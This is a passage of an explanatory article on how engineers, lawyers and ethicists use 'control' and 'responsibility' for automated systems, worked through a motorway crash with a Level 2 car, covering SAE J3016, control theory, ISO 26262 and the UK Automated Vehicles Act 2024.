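# What "control" and "responsibility" mean for automated systems in engineering, law and ethics

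## Why does "the driver was in control, so the driver is responsible" have no single meaning?

"The driver was in control, so the driver is responsible" is an ordinary thing to say about a person supervising a car that steers and brakes itself. Such a car is an automated system, meaning a machine that performs a task without continuous human input. Other examples are weapons that select their own targets and software agents that book travel or write code. When one of these systems does harm, people want to know who controlled it and who is responsible, but engineers, lawyers and ethicists use those words for different things. To an engineer, control mostly means how a machine keeps some quantity near a target. Lawyers often treat control as a condition for a duty, or for liability, which is exposure to a legal sanction such as punishment or an order to pay damages. Ethicists want to know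 whether a person had enough control to deserve blame.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a motorway. One feature keeps it centred in its lane and another holds its speed and its gap to the traffic ahead. The driver is watching the road. A lorry has stopped ahead in the same lane. The driver expects the car to slow down, as it has many times before. About two seconds before impact, the driver realises that it won't, and brakes too late. The crash injures someone in the lorry.

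An engineer, a lawyer and an ethicist who agree on what happened on the motorway may still judge this sentence differently. The engineer may call "the driver was in control" false, because until the last two seconds the car's own control loops were repeatedly measuring and correcting its position and speed without any input from the driver. The lawyer may call it true, because the driver sat at the wheel and could override the system at any moment, though statutes differ on whether that is enough. The ethicist can agree with the lawyer and still hesitate to blame the driver, because the car covered 60 metres in those two seconds and nobody could have used the override in time.

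The "so" is also unclear, because the step from control to responsibility differs between fields. An engineer's description of a feedback loop implies nothing about responsibility. A lawyer needs a legal rule to get from control to liability, and an ethicist needs a view about what makes blame fair.

The same difficulty comes up with weapons. *Translating Geek Speak for Lawyers*, an article on lethal autonomous weapon systems, describes lawyers losing interest when engineers discuss reliability and control theory, and engineers doing the same when international law comes up.

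### The word "control" in the driving standard

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), usually called J3016, strongly discourages phrases like "the driver has control". Section 7.3 explains that in law, "control", "actual physical control" and "ability to control" can each mean something different, and that these meanings need not have much to do with an engineer's control loop. It also warns that "the driver does not have control" might wrongly suggest that humans have lost all authority over the vehicle. Authority here means the recognised power to direct, override or stop a system, whether or not anyone uses it or could use it in time.

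SAE J3016 replaces "control" with "operate" and "performance of the dynamic driving task". That task covers everything a driver does in real time to move through traffic: steering, regulating speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It does not include choosing a destination. These terms make it possible to specify which parts of the task the person performs and which parts the machine performs. The document uses "control" only in the names of two engineering functions, lateral and longitudinal vehicle motion control, which are roughly steering and speed.

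The passage is still in force. In the 2021 edition, SAE International (2021) replaced "this Recommended Practice" with "this document" and tidied a citation, but did not change the argument. That edition is also an ISO document, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which remains the published version. A revision began in August 2023, according to the page of the same title from DIN, the German standards body. Its planned number includes the letters CD, for committee draft, which ISO (2026) describes as a first important step, a text that a technical committee studies before it goes to a wider vote.

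J3016 is best known for its six levels, which later sections refer to by number.

| Level | What the system does | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Nothing sustained; it may warn or brake in an emergency | Drive |
| 1, driver assistance | Steering or speed | Everything else, and supervise |
| 2, partial | Steering and speed | Watch the road, respond to events, supervise |
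| 3, conditional | The whole driving task, under set conditions | Take over when the system requests it or the vehicle evidently fails |
| 4, high | The whole task, including reaching a safe stop, under set conditions | Nothing while it is running |
| 5, full | The same, wherever a human driver could manage | Nothing while it is running |

J3016's terms are much clearer than "the driver was in control". The car that hit the lorry was at Level 2, which means the system was steering and regulating speed, and the driver had the job of noticing the lorry and responding to it.

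An SAE level records the manufacturer's design intention. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who also holds an engineering appointment, has called the levels "a promise by the automaker to the user" about what the system will do under given conditions. The role a level gives a person is the one the design expects, whatever the person is really doing. In SAE's own example, the user of a Level 3 system who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat is still the "fallback-ready user", though in no condition to take over. J3016 also describes itself as a convention that imposes no requirements. A driver or manufacturer who cites it in court shows who had which job, but not who must pay for the damage.

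Drivers sometimes misunderstand what they are responsible for. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which system names containing "auto" rather than "assist" made drivers feel less responsible for driving safely. The same research found that 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before any Level 3 car had reached the European market. J3016's critics have proposed simpler schemes for the public, but some of these use terms that J3016 discourages. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, for example, has published a set of three driving modes. According to Kim and colleagues, the "automated" mode assigns "full responsibility to the vehicle, granting it complete control", although the driver must resume driving on request. A car cannot stand trial or pay damages, so "responsibility" here can only mean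 the job of driving, but a motorist could easily take it to mean that someone else will pay for any damage.

J3016 also rejects the word "autonomous", for a similar reason. The University of Queensland's *Autonomy* explains that philosophers and lawyers use the word for the capacity to make one's own rules and follow them, while engineers use it for a machine's ability to do a task without real-time human interaction. A lane-keeping car is autonomous only in the engineers' sense. The word "automated" does not imply that the machine governs itself.

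### Smith's diagnosis and his remedy

Part of J3016's advice on "control" comes from Smith's work. His fullest short account of the word's problems, *Controlling Humans and Machines* (2016), comes from the debate over weapons. In it, he observes that the object of control can be an actor or an action, and that its effect can be "to check or to commandeer". Both distinctions apply to motorway driving. A driver who switches off lane-centring is controlling an actor, the automated system, while a driver who presses the brake is controlling an action. To check something is to hold it within limits, as a speed limiter does, and to commandeer it is to take it over entirely.

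Only commandeering implies total authority. Two parties can check the same action at once. In Smith's example, a human and an automated system can each veto an attack. Both have plenty of power over what happens, but there is no good answer to which of them is "in control".

He also distinguishes being able to control something from actually controlling it. Two treaties on road traffic, from 1949 and 1968, require that drivers "shall at all times be able to control their vehicles", and European officials worried that this ruled out automated driving. States then amended one of the treaties. Smith infers from the amendment that states regard drivers as still "able" if they can override the system or switch it off. The amendment also allows systems that nobody can override, provided they meet international vehicle regulations. The driver behind the lorry was in control until the impact in the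 first sense, but in the second sense had controlled nothing for the previous twenty minutes except the brake, which was applied too late. Combined with the two objects and two effects, this distinction already gives eight possible senses of "in control".

Smith, quoted in J3016, recommends that people describe the control system they have in mind before they use the word "control". The description should cover the system's goals, inputs, processes and outputs, as far as a human designer has fixed them, and then the authority that the people and computers involved have over whatever the designer left open. For the motorway car, the goals might be a position in the lane, a set speed and a minimum gap, and the inputs might be readings from cameras or radar. The process would compare the readings with the goals and work out a correction, and the outputs would be movements of the steering, throttle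 and brakes. The driver would have the authority to override the system by steering or braking at any time and to switch it off, and the system would have the authority to hand the task back.

An engineer, a lawyer and an ethicist could all accept that description. They would still disagree about the driver, but their disagreement would now be substantive, such as how much a right to brake matters with two seconds left. The description covers who may intervene, but not whether anyone could have done so in time. An ethicist would want that added, and so would many juries.

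Smith does not expect definitions to clear up the confusion completely, because a defined term keeps its old associations and people drop the qualifications that made it precise. His example is "meaningful human control", the phrase used in weapons debates for whatever kind of human control is thought sufficient to keep people answerable. Its original proponents meant control over each individual attack, but others soon applied it to weapon systems in general, which is a looser demand.

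Smith also thinks the word "control" implies too favorable a view of human beings. If human control is good in itself, anything that reduces it looks suspect, including devices that would save lives. Most cars lack speed limiters and alcohol ignition locks, which he argues could substantially improve road safety by restricting what drivers can do. Geofencing that stopped a soldier from firing on a hospital would also reduce that soldier's control. His point is fair, because "the driver was in control" can sound reassuring even when the driver was the main danger.

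### In, on and off the loop

People often classify automated systems by the human's position relative to a "loop". With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's decision before it takes the critical step. A weapon, for example, fires only on command. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human off the loop (many people say "out of the loop"), nobody can intervene once the system is running, or nobody is expected to.

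Smith calls casual use of these phrases "particularly unhelpful", because they obscure the system they are supposed to describe. J3016 describes driving as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop is steering and speed, the next is noticing things and reacting to them, and the outermost is deciding whether to travel and where to. In the motorway example, the Level 2 driver is "on" the innermost loop, as a supervisor, and "in" the next, as the person who has to spot the lorry. A Level 4 passenger is outside both of these loops but still chooses the destination. One could therefore answer yes or no for either car if asked only whether the human is "in the loop". The phrases are usable as long as the speaker says which loop they mean.

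### What "responsible" adds

Someone might have said on the morning of the crash that the driver was responsible for watching the road. That is prospective responsibility, a duty held before an event to bring something about or prevent it. To say afterwards that the driver is responsible for the crash is to assign retrospective responsibility, which is answerability, blame or liability for something that has happened. Smith puts the pair more briefly as obligation and liability, and notes that legal questions about control become pressing where the law ties one to the other. The two can come apart. A driver can neglect the duty and be lucky, or fulfil it and hit the lorry anyway. The opening sentence runs them together, because "responsible" fits both and the job of supervising is easy to mistake for guilt about the result. (Philosophers of law divide the word more finely, into four senses.)

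Retrospective responsibility also depends on who is judging and for what purpose. In criminal law the state prosecutes people to condemn and punish offenders and to deter others. The prosecution must normally prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and serious offences usually require some fault in the accused. In civil law one party sues another, most often for compensation. In English-speaking countries the claimant generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and some rules make an owner or a manufacturer pay even without fault. So a prosecutor could decline to charge the driver while the person in the lorry recovers damages from the driver, the manufacturer or both. Moral judgement, which requires no court, concerns whether it is appropriate to praise someone, blame them or demand their reasons.

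Wherever these words appear, the reader therefore needs to know who controls what and by what means, and who is responsible for what and in what sense. The sentence about the motorway could mean that the driver could override the brakes by pressing a pedal and had a duty to watch the road, so the driver must pay for the injury. A court can test that against local civil law. The sentence could also mean that the driver could have stopped the car with the same pedal, so the driver deserves blame. That depends on whether someone who had seen the car brake correctly many times had any reason to doubt that it would do so this time.

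## What do engineers mean by control?

The engineer who said that the motorway driver was not in control was thinking of a control loop, a repeated cycle in which a controller measures a process, compares it with a goal and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this with room temperature. Engineers also use "control" for a mathematical property of machines, for a person's job of supervising a computer, and for the work of keeping a whole organisation safe. One car safety standard uses "controllability" for the share of drivers who could avoid being hurt or hurting someone.

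### A control loop, step by step

Cruise control makes a convenient example because it regulates only one quantity, speed. A single cycle goes like this:

1. The driver sets a goal, say 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Engineers call it the set point.
2. A sensor measures the actual speed. In the version that Control Guru's *Components of a Control Loop* describes, a magnet and coil produce clicks as the drive shaft turns, and the click rate stands for the speed.
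3. The controller subtracts the measured speed from the goal. The difference is the error, and the controller works out a command from it.
4. An actuator carries out the command by opening or closing the throttle.
5. The process, which here is the car on its road, responds. So-called disturbances such as hills, wind and passing trucks also affect it.
6. The sensor measures the new speed and sends it back to the controller. This is feedback, and the cycle starts again.

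Without feedback, the controller could only hold the throttle at the position that should give 20 m/s on a flat road. According to lecture slides from the University of Illinois, this rarely works well because hills and wind affect the speed, and no model of the engine and tyres is exact. A controller with feedback can correct a loss of speed without information about its cause.

Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, simulated such a controller for a car of 1,600 kg. Their throttle runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and the controller computes

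throttle = 0.5 × error + 0.1 × accumulated error

where the accumulated error is the sum of past errors over time. At a steady 20 m/s on the flat, the error is zero and the accumulated term alone holds the throttle at 0.17. If the car slows to 19.5 m/s, the first term adds 0.25 at once, and the second keeps growing for as long as the car is too slow. When the simulated car met a hill of 4 degrees, it lost less than 1 m/s and was back at the set speed after 20 seconds. On a hill of 6 degrees the throttle reached its limit, and for a while the controller called for more than the engine could deliver. The loop was working as designed on both hills.

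A control loop can also work as designed while the car it controls drives into a lorry. Letendre (2020) warns in *Translating Geek Speak for Lawyers* that a robot's controller acts on a representation of the world built from sensor readings, which may differ from what is there. If the motorway car's sensors miss the lorry, the goal stays at 30 m/s, the measured speed is 30 m/s and the error is zero, so in the narrowest engineering sense the car's speed is well controlled until the impact.

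### Kalman's test

Before building a controller for a process, an engineer may want to know whether the process can be steered at all. Kalman (1960), in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, made this question precise. His formulation starts from the "state" of the process, which Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, describes as the least information about the past needed to predict how the process will respond to future inputs. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough.

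Kalman's theory covers processes that obey the equation

x′ = Ax + Bu

where x is the list of state variables, x′ is the rate at which they change, and u is the input, such as pressure on a pedal. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input pushes on it. A state is controllable if some input can bring it to the target state in a finite time, which may depend on the starting point. If this holds for every state, the process is completely controllable. In the modern wording, which lecture notes from Texas A&M University use, some input must be able to take the process from any state to any other in a finite time.

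The test uses only A and B. Engineers write B, AB, A²B and so on, up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, side by side as one matrix, where n is the number of state variables. The process is completely controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that it has n columns of which none is a combination of the others. Roughly, B lists what the input changes directly, and AB lists what those changes go on to change. Glad's *Linear Systems* (2014) gives the same test for processes that move in discrete steps, as they do for a digital controller.

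For the car, let p be position, v speed and u the acceleration that the pedals produce. Then p′ = v and v′ = u. Writing matrices row by row, with semicolons between the rows:

A = [0 1; 0 0], B = [0; 1], AB = [1; 0]

[B, AB] = [0 1; 1 0]

The two columns are independent, so the rank is 2 and the car is completely controllable. The pedals change speed directly (B), and speed then changes position (AB).

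Some processes fail the test, such as Kalman's example of two identical processes that share one input. Two identical cars wired to a single pedal would fail for the same reason. The pedal pushes both cars equally, so the driver can't use it to affect the gap between them.

Passing this test is a weak result. Kalman also considered inputs that cannot exceed a fixed size, as real brakes can't, and for some processes this limit shrinks the set of controllable states. It doesn't for the car in this model, where weaker brakes only make the car take longer and travel further on the way to its target. The definition also puts no condition on the route. A car that can't stop before the lorry still counts as completely controllable, because in the model it can pass through the spot where the lorry stands, halt beyond it and reverse.

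### Controllable, and still too late

Suppose the lorry stands just beyond a crest, so that it first comes into view 100 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to take over, the car covers 75 metres in that time. Braking from 30 m/s at 7 m/s², which is hard braking, takes another v²/2a = 900/14 ≈ 64 metres. The driver needs 139 metres and has 100. Braking starts with 25 metres left, so the speed at the lorry is

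√(30² − 2 × 7 × 25) = √550 ≈ 23 m/s

or about 84 km/h. The car still has 61% of its kinetic energy.

The result depends heavily on the 2.5 seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on handovers in Level 3 cars. They count takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10%. In a meta-analysis they cite, the studies' mean times ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. Figures from four manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers in real cars, average only 1.14 seconds. Younger drivers in dense traffic averaged 3.52 seconds in another study. Each of these times gives a different ending to the same approach:

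| Takeover time | Distance covered before braking | Speed at the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s (real cars) | 34 m | None: the car stops about 1.5 m short |
| 2.5 s (the example) | 75 m | 23 m/s |
| 2.72 s (average across studies) | 82 m | 25 m/s |
| 3.52 s (younger drivers, dense traffic) | All 100 m | 30 m/s |

The pedal, the brakes and the driver's right to use them are the same in every row. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically skewed to the right, so a fair number of people need much longer than the mean. Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds between the request and the hazard, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 210 metres. Some researchers doubt that 7 seconds is enough.

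These figures mostly come from drivers who received a request to take over. The driver of a Level 2 car often gets none, because the system may not detect that anything is wrong. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that takeover alerts were associated with 64.7% shorter takeover times. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) reports a simulator experiment on "silent" failures, in which the system missed a hazard and gave no alarm. Participants never took over in 32 of 218 events, although they had practised one such failure beforehand and the hazard or some clue to it was in view for 8 to 15 seconds. Some of them even had displays of what the system had detected or planned to do.

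Assuming that the driver brakes at 7 m/s² from the first instant is also optimistic. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers on real roads. In the events where the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead, the median peak braking was 3.3 m/s², and only 17% of drivers exceeded 5 m/s². Many of them may have had no need to brake harder. Still, the danger can keep growing after a driver has taken over and started braking. In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged, the time left before a collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

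### Having enough responses

A driver may also run out of suitable things to do. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early theorist of cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things, expressed this as the law of requisite variety. "Variety" is a measure of how many distinct states something can take. As *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains, a regulator that reacts in the same way to two different disturbances will end up with two different results, and at most one of them can be the result it was meant to secure. In symbols,

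V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(E) is the variety left in the outcomes that matter, V(D) the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses, and K the variety that passive buffering absorbs, as a car's suspension absorbs small bumps. The subtraction works if one measures variety in bits, that is, in doublings. Eight disturbances make 3 bits and four responses make 2. Without buffering, at least 1 bit remains, so there will be at least two different outcomes where the designer wanted one.

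A cruise control that holds its speed whether the lane is empty or blocked by a stationary lorry responds the same way to two disturbances. This is a reasonable argument for keeping a person in the car, because a person can swerve, sound the horn or leave at the next exit. But most of these options disappear as the lorry gets closer. With two seconds left, the driver can only brake or swerve, and traffic in the next lane may rule out swerving.

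Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objects that the law is "a limited tautology", and that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good options. Ashby had a more ambitious view of the law, and in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) he related it to Claude Shannon's theorem about how much noise a correction channel can remove. The law's counting of disturbances and responses is sound, but it assumes that each disturbance needs its own response. This is often false on the road, where stopping early is a good response to a lorry, a fallen tree or a queue. A system with one well-chosen response may therefore do better than one with many. Dewhurst's warning is fair for anyone who judges a supervisor's control by the number of buttons on the console.

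### A person who supervises

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, developed the idea of supervisory control, in which a computer runs the control loop through its own sensors and actuators while a person sets its goals, watches it and sometimes steps in. Sheridan divided the person's work into planning, teaching the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from experience. The motorway driver plans by choosing a route, teaches by setting the speed and gap, monitors by watching the road and intervenes by braking. The driver might also learn by remembering any time the system failed to respond to a stationary vehicle.

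Part of the idea of supervisory control came from work in the 1960s on remote manipulators, including machines in space that an operator on Earth could direct only with a delay. Because of that delay, it made sense for the operator to send a goal and let the machine run the fast control loop itself. In a supervised car, the brakes respond to the pedal almost immediately, and most of the delay comes from the supervisor, who has to notice the problem before responding.

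Letendre describes a similar military scheme, the four levels of autonomy in a 2011 US Defense Department roadmap. At the "human supervised" level, both the person and the system can start an action in response to sensor data, but the system can do so only within its current tasks. At the "fully autonomous" level, the system turns a person's goals into tasks and carries them out without further interaction. A person could still step in during an emergency, though possibly after a significant delay. Since a person can intervene at both levels, calling a system "supervised" means little unless somebody also states how quickly the supervisor's command takes effect.

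Supervising an automated system can also become doing the task with it. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, built two kinds of steering for a driving simulator. In "traded control", a driver who applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel cut the automation's authority to zero, and the automation regained it gradually once the driver had eased off for more than a second. In "haptic shared control", both could turn the wheel at once, while the driver felt the automation's force and the automation measured the driver's. Under traded control, one can say who was steering at a given instant, but under shared control there may be no single answer because the two torques add together.

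A logged handover can be misleading because the log entry marks when the system disengaged, which is a different event from the driver's first response. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act while the system was still engaged, though the median lead was only 0.08 seconds.

Supervisory control relies on the supervisor's attention but tends to reduce it. George and colleagues cite research showing that people who switch from doing a task to watching it become less vigilant and react more slowly.

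### What any controller needs

Nancy Leveson, also at MIT, applies control theory to accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), a controller may be a computer, a person or an organisation, and it needs a goal, a means of acting on the process, a model of the process, and feedback about its state. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who write about safety management in nuclear power, give a very similar list: "a system model, observability, controllability and a preference function". A preference function ranks outcomes from better to worse, so it serves as a goal.

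The four conditions describe the motorway crash better than the question of who was in control. The car's system had a goal and working brakes, but its model contained no lorry. The driver had a goal, a brake pedal and a clear view, but until two seconds before impact the driver's model wrongly included a car that would slow down by itself. Either controller could have prevented the crash if its model had been accurate. Failures similar to the car's happen on real roads. In 97 of 323 rapid-closing events, Wang and Zhou found that a vehicle plainly visible on the video was missing from the recorded data, late to appear in it or inconsistent with it. They could not tell which component was at fault.

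Leveson also counts organisations outside the car as controllers. A manufacturer controls the design and gets feedback from tests and crash reports. A regulator controls the manufacturer, and one that never receives crash reports lacks feedback, as does a driver with a fogged windscreen. Most of the control these organisations have is prior control, meaning limits on a system's behaviour that people set before it runs. The driver's braking is contemporaneous control, which changes what the system does while it is running.

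Leveson's *STPA Handbook* introduces a practical form of this thinking, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards that go beyond the failure of single components. Analysts take each control action, such as "brake", and ask how it could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Software can meet all its written requirements and still do one of these things, because the people who wrote the requirements may not have considered a lorry standing in the lane.

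### "Controllability" in the car safety standard

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines controllability differently from Kalman. It means the ability of the people involved to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time, whereas Kalman's definition sets no time limit.

Engineers apply the standard early in development. They imagine a fault, such as a steering motor that pulls to one side, and rate it on three scales. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper on electric motors built into wheels, lists these as the severity of the possible harm, the probability of being in a situation where the fault matters (exposure), and controllability. Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, and higher levels require stricter development work. The last column below shows the level when severity and exposure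 are both at their worst, meaning that the harm could be fatal and the driving situation is common.

| Class | Description | Drivers or other people involved who can usually avoid the harm | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone; no percentage | None |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% | D |

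A sudden jump in the radio's volume would be C0. Loss of braking on all four wheels would be C3.

The percentages are less certain than they look. *Agonising Over ASILS* identifies quantifying controllability as a particular concern, and few manufacturers can test a dangerous fault on hundreds of ordinary drivers. The standard's guidance on C2 describes a test with 20 valid runs, all of them successful. If only 85% of drivers could control the fault, the probability of 20 successes in a row would be 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. A perfect result is therefore good evidence that at least 85% of drivers could control the fault, but the definition requires 90%.

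The estimate also assumes typical drivers who hold a licence, are not too tired to drive and take due care. A C1 rating means that engineers expected at least 99 in 100 such drivers to avoid the harm. It does not show whether the driver in a particular crash could have avoided it. An article in Autonomous Vehicle International words this carefully: a person's ability to override the automation and avoid injury "is estimated by Controllability". In a courtroom, "the fault was controllable" could easily sound like a finding that the driver should have controlled it.

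Manufacturers also benefit from optimism about drivers, because a fault that drivers can handle gets a lower integrity level, which makes development cheaper. The silent-failure experiment gives some reason for caution, since its participants took over in 186 of 218 events, or 85%. If drivers avoided harm as often as they took over, the failures would still belong in class C3. The comparison is rough because the experiment mixed several hazards and ran in a simulator.

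Many silent failures may not fall under ISO 26262. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) quotes the standard's definition of functional safety, which covers hazards from the "malfunctioning behavior" of electrical and electronic systems. If designers never meant a Level 2 system to respond to stationary vehicles, it is not malfunctioning when it does not respond to one. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from functions that work as intended but are not good enough for the situation.

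### What engineers leave out

None of these definitions includes authority. A hacker who steers the car from a laptop could pass Kalman's test and meet all four of Leveson's conditions without any right to drive it. The car's owner, sitting in the passenger seat, may have the right to tell the driver to slow down but no way to slow the car directly.

Knowledge of wrongdoing is also missing. A control loop's goal is a number, and cruise control will hold 30 m/s past a school as accurately as on a motorway. Suppose two drivers brake for the lorry at the same instant. One had read in the manual that the system often misses stationary vehicles, but was typing a message anyway. The other had never seen the warning and was watching the road. The cars' positions, speeds and inputs are identical, so there is no difference between the drivers in Kalman's mathematics. There is a difference under Leveson's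 conditions, but the first driver is the better-equipped controller because that driver has the better model of the process. The same knowledge makes the typing harder to excuse.

The definitions also don't settle who has to answer for the crash. Kalman deliberately left history out of his idea of a state. In the mechanics he took as his model, how particles came to have their present positions and momenta is "immaterial" to what they do next. But someone who has to explain a crash will be asked almost entirely about history, such as how fast they had been driving, how long they had been awake and why they trusted the system. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, writes that the most effective accident models "will go beyond assigning blame" and help engineers learn about all the factors involved. That is a sensible aim for preventing the next crash, but an analysis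 of this kind might find weak control by the driver, the software team, the manufacturer's managers and the regulator without settling which of them should pay.

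## What does the law count as control?

Lawyers often use "control" for the connection between a person and a machine, or between two people, that makes it fair to impose a duty or a punishment, or to make someone pay. Under some rules, people have control only while they are directing what happens. Other rules require only that they could have directed it. Sometimes a statute defines who has control, whatever that person was doing. The driver who hit the lorry could have braked all along but did so only at the end, so whether the driver had control before then depends on the rule.

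### Control exercised in fact

Section 1 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines "control" of a vehicle narrowly, as control of its motion. A car travels "autonomously" if its own equipment is controlling it and no one is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". The Act therefore treats monitoring as separate from control, whereas J3016 counts both as parts of the driving task.

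The Level 2 car on the motorway was not travelling autonomously in this sense, because its driver was watching the road so that they could step in. According to the government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the feature therefore counts only as driver assistance, and the driver "remains responsible for exercising proper control of the vehicle". This use of "control" is looser than the one in section 1, under which equipment had been controlling the car's motion for twenty minutes.

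If the government had instead authorised the car to drive itself on motorways, the driver would become a "user-in-charge" when they engaged the feature. Section 46 of the Act defines a user-in-charge as an individual who is in the vehicle and "in position to exercise control" of it, but "is not controlling it".

The two halves of that definition have opposite effects. Because users-in-charge are not controlling the car, section 47 gives them immunity from offences "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven", which includes its use of signals and lights. If the car speeds, its user commits no speeding offence. The explanatory notes justify this on the ground that the government will already have judged the car able to drive safely and lawfully without anyone monitoring the road. They also point out that many traffic offences are strict liability, meaning that the prosecution need not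 prove fault. Without the immunity, a court could convict a user who had done nothing wrong. (Compensation is a separate matter. An Act of 2018 makes the car's insurer pay first.)

Because users-in-charge could control the car, however, section 49 treats them as "the driver of, and driving, the vehicle" when other laws apply to drivers. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) says they must stay awake and in the driving seat, hold a suitable licence and keep within the alcohol and drug limits. They do not have to watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen, but not a mobile phone. Section 49 also stops courts from treating what the car did as the user's doing when it was not. A user who climbs into the back seat remains the user-in-charge until somebody else takes over or the feature disengages.

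The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or a badly placed car that the user chose to leave. It also does not apply if the feature is running outside its authorised conditions because of tampering that the user did or knew about. The most important exception on a motorway concerns the car handing driving back to the user.

The Act calls the car's request a "transition demand", a demand that the user take control by the end of a set period. Under section 7, the government must impose requirements for these demands, as far as is reasonably practicable. Anyone who might legally be the user, including people with disabilities, must be able to perceive the demand, and the period must be long enough for them to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, signal when the period ends, and deal safely with a user who has not responded.

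The Act does not fix the length of the period. The Department for Transport cites a UN regulation on automated lane-keeping, which requires at least 10 seconds, after which the car must bring itself to a safe stop. At 30 m/s, 10 seconds is 300 metres. A newer draft UN regulation has no minimum and leaves the manufacturer to justify its choice. With a period of 10 seconds, the Act would apply to five versions of the motorway journey like this:

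| Time since the demand | What happens | Is the user immune? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | The car is still driving itself and hits the lorry | Yes |
| 8 seconds | The user takes over, but the lorry is already too close for any careful and competent driver to avoid | Yes |
| 8 seconds | The user takes over with room to stop, and carelessly brakes too late | No |
| 12 seconds | The user has ignored the demand, and the car stops in its lane as its authorisation allows | No |
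| 12 seconds | The user has ignored the demand, and the car breaches the requirement to deal safely with that | Yes |

A user without immunity is not automatically guilty, since the prosecution still has to prove an offence. In the second row, the user was controlling the car's motion at the moment of impact, but by then control was useless. The Act sensibly takes this into account, whereas Kalman's definition leaves the problem open. In the fourth row, the user never touches the wheel and so never controls the car in the sense of section 1, but still becomes answerable for how it drives because they had the power to take over and were properly asked to do so.

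Some users may find this harsh, because section 48 has no exception for people who are merely slow. The mean takeover time in one of the studies discussed earlier was almost 20 seconds, though its drivers may have had no reason to hurry. Under section 51, anyone who relies on the immunity must also prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not run out. In the situation in the last row, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

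Section 6 gives the company behind the car, the "authorised self-driving entity", "general responsibility" for ensuring that the car continues to satisfy the self-driving test. This is more limited than taking over the driver's responsibility, although the explanatory notes describe the entity as "legally responsible for the way an authorised automated vehicle drives". A car satisfies the test if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Legally" here means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, so a single violation does not show that the car has failed the test.

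The entity is not guilty of the driving offence either. Instead, the Act provides that the vehicle itself can "commit a traffic infraction" by doing something that would be an offence if an individual did it. The regulator may then fine the entity, order it to put things right, or suspend the car's authorisation. The entity can itself commit some crimes, such as misleading the regulator about safety, but not careless driving. Its general responsibility is prospective, and its control over the car is mostly prior control.

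For cars that need no user-in-charge, section 12 provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Section 53 makes it an offence to use a vehicle that nobody is controlling or in a position to control, unless an authorised feature is engaged and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. According to the explanatory notes, the purpose is to ensure that some human or company is always responsible for the vehicle's operation.

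Very little of this is in force. The official revised text, which covers changes up to 11 June 2026, marks the definitions, the immunity and the duties described above as prospective. Two provisions took effect in January 2026, extending older offences, such as tampering with a vehicle, to software. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a permit scheme for automated passenger services followed on 15 May, and most of the rest depends on secondary legislation. The government aims to have the full system in place from the second half of 2027.

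Some passenger services may start sooner. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that companies testing cars in London hoped to launch services before the end of the year, with government permits and Transport for London's consent. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" to market cars in the UK that are not officially recognised as self-driving. In the meantime, a British motorist who stops watching the road because the car seems to be driving safely cannot claim the Act's immunity.

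### Power to control, used or not

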